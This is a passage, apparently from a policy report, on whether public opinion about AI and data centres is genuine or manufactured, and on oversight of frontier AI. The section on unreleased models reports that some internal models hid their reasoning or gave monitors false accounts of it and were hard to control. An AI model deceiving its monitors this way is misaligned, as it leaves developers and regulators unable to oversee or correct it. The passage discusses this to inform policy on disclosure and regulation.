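A panel like this is slow and expensive, which is a reason to try replacing the people with AI. Jang and colleagues tried this by building 498 artificial participants from the records of real Korean respondents and having each of six language models play all of them. At the start, between 29 and 89 percent of the artificial participants who took a side wanted to resume construction, depending on the model, compared with 57 percent of the real panel. After a simulated debate, all six versions had a majority for stopping. The results were much the same when the artificial participants could not see each other's arguments, so the debate itself had little effect. Simulated respondents are unreliable in ordinary polls too. Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that they tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make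 some answers look nearly universal. A company that presented such results as public opinion would be claiming support that no real people had expressed.

Deliberation can move opinion about nuclear power in either direction. Matsui (2020) compared the Korean poll with one that the Japanese government held in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster. Support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in the Japanese poll. The two governments asked different questions in very different circumstances, so the contrast doesn't show that either public was misled.

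### Britain's debate on genetically modified crops

In 2003, the British government paid for a national debate, *GM Nation?*, on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. Anyone could attend one of several hundred local meetings or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people returned one. More than half said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and 86 percent were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food.

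The obvious weakness is that the participants chose themselves. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* argues that open meetings and online forums attract lobbyists and people with strong feelings, and *GM Nation?* seems to be a good example. That summer, researchers led by the psychologist Nick Pidgeon surveyed a representative sample of the British public and found that 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent were neither for nor against. The debate's results correctly showed that opponents outnumbered supporters, but they barely reflected the large undecided group.

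The organisers had expected the problem, so they also recruited 77 members of the general public, who met in small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject, and then met again. They became more worried about the risks as they learned more, but also more willing to accept that GM crops might have some benefits, for example in medicine or in poor countries. This was some evidence against the claim, often made by supporters of GM crops, that the opposition was just ignorance. But 77 people are too few for precise estimates, and there was no control group.

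The timing was a worse problem, because the government published the first results of its years-long field trials on GM crops and wildlife in October 2003, after the debate had ended. Fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had less wildlife than fields of the conventional crops, while fields of GM maize had more than fields of conventional maize. Even conscientious participants had therefore formed their opinions without the most relevant new facts. A council that wants informed opinion on driverless taxis should likewise get the test results before it schedules a public debate.

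### When information divides people

In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested whether people who learn the same facts come to agree. Their subject was nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. They surveyed about 1,800 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about it, and measured each person's cultural values. "Hierarchical individualists" are comfortable with differences in rank and dislike interference with markets, and "egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and more collective responsibility.

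A random part of the sample got almost no information before giving an opinion. Around six in ten hierarchical individualists in this group thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and so did a similar share of egalitarian communitarians. The rest of the sample first read two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks. Among these readers, an estimated 86 percent of hierarchical individualists and only 23 percent of egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, so a balanced briefing had created a gap of about 60 points.

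Kahan attributes this to people giving more weight to information that suits their values. Those who are generally suspicious of industry noticed the risks, while those who generally admire it noticed the benefits. The experiment also explains why earlier surveys found that people who knew about nanotechnology tended to like it. People who like new technology were more likely to have read about it, as in the example of the enthusiasts and sceptics.

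Kahan's readers read only two paragraphs and, unlike participants in a deliberative poll, could not question an expert or talk to anyone with different values. A weekend of doing so might have narrowed the gap. The Maryland results suggest that information does not always divide people on AI. After ten arguments about testing, Republicans and Democrats were only 3 points apart. But the Maryland programme compared parties rather than cultural values, and AI had not yet become a strongly partisan issue. If the parties take opposite sides, the same briefing could have a different effect.

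A divided public can still be an informed one, because people who understand the same facts may want different things. If the hierarchical individualists have understood the risks and think they are worth taking, and the egalitarian communitarians have understood the benefits but think the risks are too great, neither group's opinion is manufactured. An opinion is harder to call informed if its holder ignored the paragraph she didn't like. To tell these cases apart, researchers should ask people which side they are on and what the best argument against it is.

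## Was the opposition to data centres manufactured?

AI companies need data centres, which are buildings full of computers that can draw as much power as a city. In 2026, many Americans opposed having one nearby. In May, the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said this opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money", meaning political money from undisclosed donors. The fund manager Gavin Baker said on a technology podcast that the opposition was starting to look like a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. WNYC reported that many of the people promoting the theory have money in AI. Senator Tommy Tuberville, the Republican candidate for governor of Alabama, also blamed "negative propaganda from China", according to Alabama Daily News (2026).

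Some people who allege foreign influence say that it amplified the opposition rather than created it. Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which has published reports on foreign influence in the dispute, argues that China wants to slow American AI because it is short of chips itself. But he says it has magnified anger in "what is otherwise an organic opposition movement", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*. An article in The Daily Wire went further, saying that bots were prompting states such as Maine to ban new data centres. Most of the evidence in this dispute is about whether a foreign campaign existed, not whether it caused the opposition.

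### Six tests

There are six questions to ask when somebody claims that an opinion was manufactured, though each can lead to a wrong answer. They are based on the conditions for informed support and the methods investigators use to find fake voices.

1. **Do the voices belong to real people?** Fake accounts prove that someone faked those accounts. They don't show that anyone else in the debate is fake, because bots also join real arguments.
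2. **Who paid, and did they say so?** Donors often give money to people who already agree with them, and payment records can't show what those people would have thought without it.
3. **Did opinion move before or after the campaign?** A campaign can't have caused a change that came before it. A later change may have had another cause, and there may have been an earlier campaign that nobody found.
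4. **Did the campaign reach enough people?** Its audience sets a limit on its effect, but investigators can only count the audience of the accounts they know about.
5. **Are people's reasons true, and are they their own?** People can be wrong without anyone's help, and a covert campaign can spread true facts.
6. **Does the opinion survive counter-arguments and learning who was behind the campaign?** The result depends on who writes the arguments, and some people drop a sound opinion because they dislike its source.

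### The fake accounts

Someone in China did fake opposition to data centres. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned. The users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans from various backgrounds, and asked for short comments and comic strips about data centres raising electricity bills. X accounts, probably fake, then posted the results with links to real news stories. The users also had ChatGPT polish work reports on how to build believable personas and avoid detection on Facebook.

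In late August, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, roughly 200 of which had posted about AI and energy (Walker, 2026, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*). X did not explain what the other accounts were doing, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*.

The two announcements may describe one campaign. The obscure hashtag "capacityauction" appears in both X's screenshots and OpenAI's report, and Renée DiResta, who studies online influence operations, thinks OpenAI had exposed part of the same network (DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*). Treating the August announcement as confirmation that the problem is spreading may therefore mean counting the same accounts twice.

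These accounts are a clear case of fabricated opposition, but many real people also oppose data centres. Hundreds of Utah residents protested against a huge project called Stratos, and more than 700 people signed a petition for a ban in the town of Oneonta, New York. Opposition to a local data centre also rose by 12.5 percentage points among people the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed in both the spring and the summer of 2026. The center recruited its panel at random, so bots could not have volunteered for it.

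### The money

The most specific accusation about money came from Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor in Stratos. He told Fox News that his staff had examined internet addresses and found "two cells" in Utah working for the Chinese government, and he named a non-profit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies. Both denied it. An internet address can show roughly where a computer is, but not who is paying its owner.

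WNYC reported that the non-profit's tax documents showed revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in other years of the past decade. The group is therefore unlikely to have been receiving millions from China, although documents from 2024 can't rule out money that arrived in 2026. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that O'Leary, who had called his evidence "irrefutable", later said he had "no evidence", and that he now faces a defamation lawsuit. If officials had believed him, they would have discounted real residents' objections and been misled about public opinion, just as they would be by a batch of forged letters.

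Other reports, including some from the American Energy Institute and the Bitcoin Policy Institute, allege foreign links in more detail. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026), the blogger Andy Masley accepts that a billionaire sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party has funded fringe American groups such as CodePink, that some of these groups now campaign against data centres, and that in one or two places they have helped to block one. But he points out that many angry locals helped them, and he thinks the ordinary local backlash is far larger than any foreign effort. His scepticism is more credible because he is unsympathetic to the movement. He describes himself as pro-market and blames much of the hostility on ideas that were fashionable when he was at college.

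More than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centres, according to the research service Heatmap Pro. Even if foreign-linked money were entirely responsible for two of these restrictions, they would make up only about 0.4 percent of the total. To show that the money mattered more widely, those who blame it would need evidence of grants that were meant for work on data centres, came before the local opposition, and reached a fair number of the groups involved.

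A letter from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asking the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing, cites an estimate that opposition campaigns have delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone, Walker reports. The estimate shows how powerful the opposition is but not who paid for it, and the two are easily confused.

### What moved first

The table shows the share of Americans who opposed a data centre in their area or near their home. Change Research and Heatmap surveyed registered voters online, and Annenberg surveyed adult citizens. The figures come from Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), Annenberg, and NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

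| Date | Change Research | Heatmap | Annenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 26% | | |
| August 2025 | | 42% | |
| December 2025 | 52% | | |
| February–March 2026 | | 51% (February) | 49% |
| April–May 2026 | 65% (April) | 71% (May) | |
| June–July 2026 | | | 61% |
| August 2026 | | about 75% | |

These figures can be compared down the columns but not across them, because the questions differ. In March 2026, Gallup found 71 percent opposed and Annenberg found 49 percent. Gallup's question, printed in Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), had no middle answer, while 30 percent of Annenberg's respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a data centre. One poll even found more people in favour of a data centre near their home (38 percent) than against it (34 percent), though 49 percent wanted a moratorium on building new ones, according to Axios' *Data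 centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

The known posts from the fake accounts on X date from January 2026. By then, opposition in Change Research's polls had already doubled. It rose 39 points in total, 26 of them before the new year, so those posts can't have caused most of the rise.

The rest of the rise came later, and its timing doesn't rule out a contribution from foreign state media. Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media mentioned data centres around 700 times between January and June, according to the security company Alethea, whose findings Roth summarises. That is about four mentions a day across all three countries, in a period when American news was full of the subject, but the mentions did overlap with the rise that Annenberg measured.

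Opposition rose by 12 points among people under 30 and by 16 among those 65 and over. The samples are too small to show that it rose more among older people, but they evidently did not lag behind. If social media had caused the rise, one might expect it to have been largest among the young. The age pattern therefore counts more against a campaign on X than against one on Facebook, which many older people use.

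The rapid change in opinion also has a simpler explanation. In early 2025 most voters told Change Research that they had heard little or nothing about data centres in their communities, yet 65 percent supported building them across the country. Many of those answers were probably non-attitudes, given by people with no real opinion on the subject. Then large projects appeared, councils held hearings, electricity bills rose, and people formed an opinion for the first time.

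### Thirty million people and ninety posts

The United States has about 240 million adult citizens, so the 12-point rise Annenberg found means that close to 30 million more of them opposed a local data centre in the summer than in the spring. A campaign that caused the rise would have needed to reach a similar number of people.

To find the accounts that X had described, Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, searched a database of suspended accounts for the "capacityauction" hashtag and found 90 posts. Stan (2026) reported in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that at least 59 of the accounts had no engagement. If those 90 posts had caused the whole rise in opposition, each would have had to change the minds of more than 300,000 people. X's announcement about the accounts got 3.2 million views, which means far more people heard about the bots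 from X than saw their posts.

Linvill searched for only one hashtag, so he may have missed some of the 200 accounts, and X has published no audience figures. But OpenAI also found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own activity. OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if people thought the opposition was Chinese, which is a reason to believe its report that the campaign failed.

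Some foreign-run pages do have real audiences. A Facebook page called "Indiana Life", run from Bangladesh, has 44,000 followers and regularly posts about the harm data centres will do to the state, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). Even if every follower were an American adult who supported data centres until the page changed their mind, it would take about 650 such pages, with no followers in common, to account for 30 million people. If each page changed the minds of 3 percent of its followers, which is close to the average effect of campaign contact in ballot measures, it would take more than 20,000 pages. The page's location also doesn't show that any government is behind it. Its owner may just have noticed that angry posts attract readers.

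Even if an ordinary campaign had reached every adult in the country and moved them all by 3 points, it would have produced only a quarter of the rise in opposition. The known foreign campaigns explain almost none of the opposition. To explain the rise, an undiscovered campaign would have had to be enormous and unusually persuasive.

### True facts from a hostile source

The Chinese accounts used false personas, but their comic strips were about something that had happened. PJM, which runs the electricity grid in all or part of 13 states, holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The posts linked to real news stories about an auction in which the price reached the maximum the rules allowed and PJM still got less capacity than it wanted.

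Richards found the same pattern in Alethea's evidence, which was mostly foreign outlets and accounts repeating American reporting. Pro-Russian accounts reposted thermal images that PBS had broadcast, and Chinese media repeated concerns about household bills from Reuters and the *New York Times*. Alethea replied that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, probably because they don't need to. It also said its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". Yet in that analysis it called data centres the first industry in which the foreign-influence playbook had "fully played out", a phrase readers could easily take as a claim about impact.

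As with the secretly paid cycling blogger, hiding the source is objectionable even when the facts are true. But exposing the source doesn't change the price of electricity, and someone who read a news story about PJM that a fake account shared has no reason to stop believing the auction results.

The best evidence about people's own reasons is a March 2025 Change Research poll that let voters answer in their own words. Nearly a third of the substantive answers mentioned energy demand, usually without prompting, and some people named projects in their own towns. The poll took place nine or ten months before the known Chinese posts on the subject. Later polls that list possible worries are less informative. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) found that 73 to 77 percent of voters were concerned about each of six problems, from noise to secret deals. ARI is an advocacy group, and such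 similar scores may reflect a general dislike of data centres rather than specific concerns.

It is less clear how much of that dislike is about data centres. In an experiment, University of Virginia researchers compared attitudes to data centres, warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. They concluded that people judge the other three on their merits, but judge data centres by what they think of the AI industry (National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, 2026). Annenberg's results fit this only partly. Opposition to data centres rose sharply while views of AI's impact stayed the same. Heavy AI users were also almost as likely to be opposed as people who never used it (60 percent compared with 64 percent), although a person can like a chatbot and distrust the company that makes it.

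### Are the opponents right about bills and water?

Opposition can be organic and still mistaken. Only 8 percent of the opponents in the poll Axios reported said they knew of a data centre near their home, so most are relying on what they have read or heard. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that few people claimed to know a lot about data centres. In September, Kennedy's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) found that many people were still unsure about them or unfamiliar with them.

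Opponents are at least partly right about electricity. They complain that households subsidise data centres' grid connections, and in seven states in the PJM grid region this is true. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects approved there in 2024 solely to connect private data centres, NationofChange reported. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95 percent of that went into general charges that all customers pay.

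The amount is smaller than the anger suggests, though. About 64 million people live in those seven states, so $4.1 billion comes to roughly $64 each, before financing costs, and utilities normally recover such costs over many years. More projects will add to it, and data centres also raise prices by competing for the same power. But connection costs can't explain an increase as large as the one Geoff Doyle of Oneonta saw. He blamed data centres for his electricity bill, which had gone from $250 in October 2025 to $529 the following July. Part of the increase may be due to the weather, since July is much hotter than October. A fair comparison would use the same month in both years.

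Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies, cites official estimates that data-centre tax breaks cost Georgia $2.5 billion in a single year and Virginia $1.6 billion. Counting all of that money as lost assumes that the companies would have built in the same places without the tax breaks.

Beliefs about water are harder to assess, because a data centre's effect on the local supply depends on how it is cooled and where it is. One that cools its computers by evaporating water could strain the supply of a small town in a dry county. One that recirculates its water, or is beside a large river, may make little difference. A resident who opposes every data centre because of water is therefore probably wrong about some of them. To judge the one planned near her, she needs to know how much water it will take and how much the area can spare. The developer knows how much water it plans to use, and if it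 doesn't disclose this, it has little reason to complain that its opponents are uninformed.

### Would the opposition survive an answer?

Researchers could test this directly by giving opponents the developer's strongest arguments, telling them about the Chinese accounts, and asking whether they are still opposed. Nobody seems to have done this, but some existing polls are similar.

In early 2026, voters favoured building data centres by 25 points if clean energy powered them, according to Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026). Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, and it ran the poll before most of the 2026 rise in opposition. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that support halved when pollsters said monthly bills would go up by $10. Many people's views therefore depend on the terms of the deal. Better terms, or honest evidence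 that bills won't rise, might win some of them over, while a general lecture on the benefits of AI probably wouldn't.

The evidence on the effect of disclosure is weaker. OpenAI published its findings on 10 June, six days before Annenberg began its summer survey, and the *New York Times* reported on foreign influence in July. Even so, opposition was higher in Heatmap's August poll than in May. Many respondents may not have heard the news, so this isn't a real test, but there is no sign that exposing the campaign made opponents reconsider. They had no reason to if most of them had never come across the campaign and were worried about their bills.

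### Did wealthy donors create the demand for AI safety rules?

Some opponents of AI regulation make a similar accusation about safety rules. They say rich donors worried about catastrophic risk, such as Dustin Moskovitz, paid for the research, advisers and campaigns that created the demand for these rules. This claim is more plausible than the one about China, because the sums are large and much of the funding is on the public record.

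The demand for AI regulation comes from real people, since it appears in random-sample surveys as well as opt-in polls. The share who told Annenberg that the government had regulated AI too little rose from 65 to 68 percent between the spring and summer of 2026, a change that could be due to chance. Over the same months, election groups on both sides spent heavily, and opposition to data centres rose by 12 points. So recent donations didn't visibly increase the demand for regulation, although they may have kept it from falling.

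The longer history is less conclusive. Concern about AI rose before the current pro-safety super PACs existed, but donors had already been funding work on AI risk for years, and that work may have influenced the experts whose warnings were widely reported in 2023. Lack of reach does not rule out an influence by pro-safety groups, since the videos that ControlAI sponsored had large audiences, unlike the Chinese posts.

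People's reasons for opposing data centres mostly don't seem to come from the donors. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that, of 13 areas AI might affect, people were most pessimistic about privacy, children's safety online and jobs. Donors who care about catastrophe are unlikely to have chosen those issues to promote. However, the survey didn't include loss of control over AI, so we don't know how it would have ranked.

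The best evidence that support for testing AI programs is informed comes from the University of Maryland's survey, in which support was high even after people had read the case against testing. No comparable evidence exists for opposition to data centres. But researchers haven't told those supporters who funds the AI safety movement and asked them again, and the survey was not about the most powerful systems, which worry the movement's donors most.

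Donors therefore probably did not create the general demand for rules. They may have had much more influence over which rules legislators see, since few voters have an opinion on the details of an AI bill and the people who draft one need funding.

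## Public support and the oversight of frontier AI

Some proposals would make public support a condition for going ahead with AI development. The best known is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. Governments would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and only with "strong public buy-in". When the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and public figures of the left and right.

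### What would count as buy-in?

Both conditions would have to be met. For example, scientists might all agree that a system was controllable, but the public might still refuse it because it would put most people out of work.

The signatories did not define "strong public buy-in", and a loose definition would be easy to satisfy. A company could cite Leading the Future's poll, in which 52 percent expected AI to have a positive impact, although that poll was not about superintelligence. plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum discussion of the letter, quotes more relevant figures: 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development, while 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe. But the 64 percent figure doesn't show how many of those people would support development after such proof.

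The signatures would also be weak evidence of public support for the ban, because the signatories selected themselves. User petitions would be weak evidence against that support for the same reason.

A stricter reading would require asking random samples of people about a particular system after they had seen its test results and heard both sides. Supporters and opponents would have to agree on the question's wording, and the majority would have to last for several months, since opinion on AI can swing within a few weeks. A body with legal authority would then have to vote. These conditions are demanding, but the public might be unable to undo the decision if it later changed its mind.

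### Users and invited participants

Companies can also point to their customers, but people can use AI without approving of how companies develop it. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, which is good evidence that people found it useful. But a woman who uses a chatbot to write letters has judged only the current version, and nobody has asked her whether the company should build a much stronger one. She may use it only because her employer expects her to. Nearly two-thirds of heavy users told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, so many of them evidently don't regard their own use as approval. People who never use AI would also be exposed to any disaster it caused.

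Asking for public input is better because people at least know they are being consulted. In 2023, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, calls such work promising but at an early stage. But Anthropic chose the question and could decide what to do with the answers.

OpenAI has long made a more modest argument from use, that releasing models gradually lets society learn about them and respond. This has some merit, since Schumpeter's smokers learned about bad cigarettes by smoking them, and the public has learned a good deal about chatbots by using them. But the argument applies only to models that companies release.

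### Models that outsiders haven't seen

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false account of it. Employees were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones.

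The sources were anonymous, and Mills published no test results, so readers can't tell how often a model deceived its monitors. But neither company disputed that the stronger models existed in the replies she quoted. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. It had already disclosed one such model, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was using it heavily for coding and generating data, among other things.

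Keeping a dangerous model inside the company may protect the public from misuse, but it prevents users, outside researchers and rival firms from discovering the model's faults. Under current law, it can also exempt the company from publishing a report on the model.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, now largely copies SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares both state laws with the EU's AI Act and the code of practice that companies can follow to comply with that act.

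| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| What the public can read | The company's plan for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each model it makes available to others | The same | A summary of training data. Most other documents go to regulators or business customers |
| What regulators learn about internal models | A summary of the company's risk assessments every three months | The same | Mainly a high-level description of safety procedures |
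| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Required even if the company never releases the model |

In all three places, regulators rely on the company's own summaries of its internal models and don't receive the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify those summaries under either state law. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it "an open question" whether the EU law covers a model used only by its maker, though Kwon and Casper think most such models would be covered once a company put them to use.

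California's definition of an incident also leaves out much of what Mills described. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm.

Legislators may not see much more than voters do. SB 53 allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, but that provision does not mention the quarterly summaries, which are also exempt from public records requests. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their assessments of internal risk. Lawmakers removed that requirement and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created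 Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. New York dropped a yearly independent audit, a whistleblower section and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

There is a reasonable case for starting with modest duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, though they want California to strengthen independent assessment. (The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has since joined OpenAI.) But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that transparency alone was no longer enough, according to The Next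 Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*.

Full publication could show competitors how a company trains its models, or show attackers, or a misaligned model, how to evade the safeguards. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, therefore propose two levels of disclosure. The public would get a general account of what internal models can do and what the company uses them for. Regulators and trusted outside examiners would also see the sensitive details, such as how much the models do without supervision. As evidence that outsiders find things companies miss, they cite a researcher from the evaluation group METR who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses.

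This seems the most important reform for judging public support. The other remedies can reveal who is speaking or whether a supporter exists. But if only the company knows how its models behave, public trust in those models is not independent evidence that they are safe.

### Letters from nobody

Officials can also receive false information about their own voters. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could write convincing letters from constituents. Students wrote letters for the left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, and the researchers gave 12 of these to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as examples. GPT-3 then produced 100 letters for each position on each issue. A program sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

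Blackwood (2023) reports in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* that legislators answered 17.3 percent of the letters written by students and 15.4 percent of those written by AI, a small but statistically significant gap. Reply rates were virtually identical on guns and health, and slightly higher for the AI on education, though that difference could be due to chance. On policing, abortion and taxes, the AI's reply rate was about 4 percentage points lower. Some of the AI's letters contained obvious mistakes, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father. Some legislators said their districts were so small that they could spot a fake by the name.

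A reply doesn't show that a letter changed a vote, or even that a legislator read it. The experiment also compared two kinds of invented letter, because the students were not real constituents writing of their own accord. It does show that legislators' offices had trouble recognising machine-written text, even from a model far weaker than today's.

Software that detects AI text is a poor solution. Kreps and Kriner cite accuracy close to 90 percent for the methods available in 2023. Suppose an office gets 1,000 letters, 100 of them written by AI, and its detector classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly. It will flag 90 of the AI letters and 90 of the 900 human ones, so half the flagged letters will have been written by people. The AI-written letters may not be fake either, because someone who struggles with written English may ask a chatbot to express a sincere opinion.

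### Verifying comments

Verifying the sender makes more sense than verifying the text. A regulator could email everyone who submits a comment and count each comment only after its sender confirms it. This would have stopped the letter in the retired teacher's name if the contractor had given her real email address. A contractor who supplied email addresses he controlled could confirm the letters himself, so a stronger system would need a phone number, an official identity check or a random audit. If investigators reached all the people named on a random sample of 300 comments and found that 20 percent had never commented, the share among all comments would probably be within about 5 percentage points of that.

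Evidence of manufactured support comes mainly from past campaigns that failed to pass as genuine. Kreps and Kriner report that only 6 percent of the comments sent to the US telecoms regulator about net neutrality in 2017 were unique, and that seven texts made up 38 percent of the total. The repetition made it obvious that something was wrong, but a similar campaign today could make every comment different.

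The objection to requiring commenters to identify themselves is that some people with good reasons to comment also have good reasons to stay anonymous. An AI company's employee might want to warn a regulator about her employer, and an immigrant might be afraid to give the government his address. A separate body could confirm that each commenter was a real person and pass on the comment without the name, though people would have to trust that body to protect their identities.

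Even a perfect system would verify only that the senders exist, not that they are typical of the public. Officials would still need a survey of a random sample to find out how many people agree with the senders.

### Showing who paid

Donor disclosure rules require political groups to name the people and companies that fund them. American super PACs already do this, but a non-profit can keep its donors secret and pass money to a super PAC, which reports only the non-profit's name. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger rules that make this money easier to trace.

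Some evidence suggests that disclosure can change behaviour. Two charities left the child-safety coalition when they learned that OpenAI was paying for it. But OpenAI's name had been in a public filing all along, so the information also needs to appear in the email or advertisement itself.

Disclosing the names of donors to unpopular causes may expose them to threats or cost them their jobs. The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1958, when Alabama sought the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. In 2021 it struck down a Californian rule requiring charities to name their major donors to the state. It has been more favourable to disclosure in elections, which it upheld in *Citizens United* (2010), the same case that freed companies to spend unlimited sums. Requiring disclosure only above a high threshold would meet much of this objection. Such a rule would identify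 a company that gives $40 million but not an engineer who gives $200 to a group that wants stricter AI rules.

The Campaign Legal Center also wants to end unlimited spending. That might make elections fairer, but it addresses a different problem, since a billionaire who pays openly for honest advertisements is not manufacturing support.

Influencers who take money to promote a product in the United States must already disclose it, and a similar rule could cover political posts. The label would have to name the original client, because "paid partnership with Urban Legend" would mean nothing to most readers. It might have little effect, since AI labels hardly affected persuasion in the experiments, although those labels identified the author and not who was paying. Enforcement would also be hard, because a regulator would need contracts and payment records and could do little about an anonymous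 account abroad.

American courts are wary of making people add statements to their political speech. In 1995, the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine a woman for handing out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. But she was spreading her own opinion, and a rule limited to paid posts would not apply to people like her. Such a rule would have to specify whether a free trip or an interview with a chief executive counts as payment.

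### The European Union's advertising rules

The EU went further in a regulation that has mostly applied since October 2025. It covers paid messages designed to influence elections or legislation, so it could apply to an AI company's advertisement about an AI law. Each message must carry a label, with information about who paid, how much, and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. Advertisers can target people online only with data those people supplied and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose. Sponsors from outside the EU may not run these ads in the three months before a vote.

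The regulation's clearest effect so far is that Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable. This removed much open persuasion along with some hidden persuasion. A large company can still hire lobbyists or fund think tanks, but a new campaign group has lost a cheap way to reach strangers. Some of the advertising money may have moved to influencers. The regulation covers their paid posts, but regulators find these harder to detect. Nobody has measured whether Europeans now encounter deceptive campaigning less often.

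The definition is also broad enough that a charity advertising its view of an AI bill has to follow the same procedures as a multinational. An exemption for small spenders would help, provided a company could not split one campaign among front groups to qualify.

### Citizens' panels with a formal role

Deliberative polls can show what people think after hearing both sides, but officials are usually free to ignore the results. A law could require a government to answer a panel's recommendations, put them to a vote in parliament, or hold a referendum on them. In the Canadian province of British Columbia, a randomly chosen assembly proposed a new voting system in 2004, and nearly 58 percent of voters supported it in a referendum the following year. It failed because the government had set the threshold at 60 percent.

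A panel of 100 citizens could be especially useful for frontier AI because its members could examine confidential evidence. Jurors sometimes hear trade secrets in a closed courtroom, and the panel could review a company's test results under similar rules. It could then publish its verdict and reasons without publishing the results.

But nobody elected the panel, and voters can't remove it. Its 100 members would also be easier to lobby or intimidate than an electorate, and the staff who write the briefing would have a lot of influence. Companies might release several models in the time it takes to organise one panel. AI tools could speed up the work, but Weinberg warns that they tend to smooth over disagreements and leave out unusual views. For example, if 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, an automatic summary may file them under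 "community impact". A panel is therefore better suited to general questions, such as how much risk is acceptable, than to approving each model.

### AI agents that speak for people

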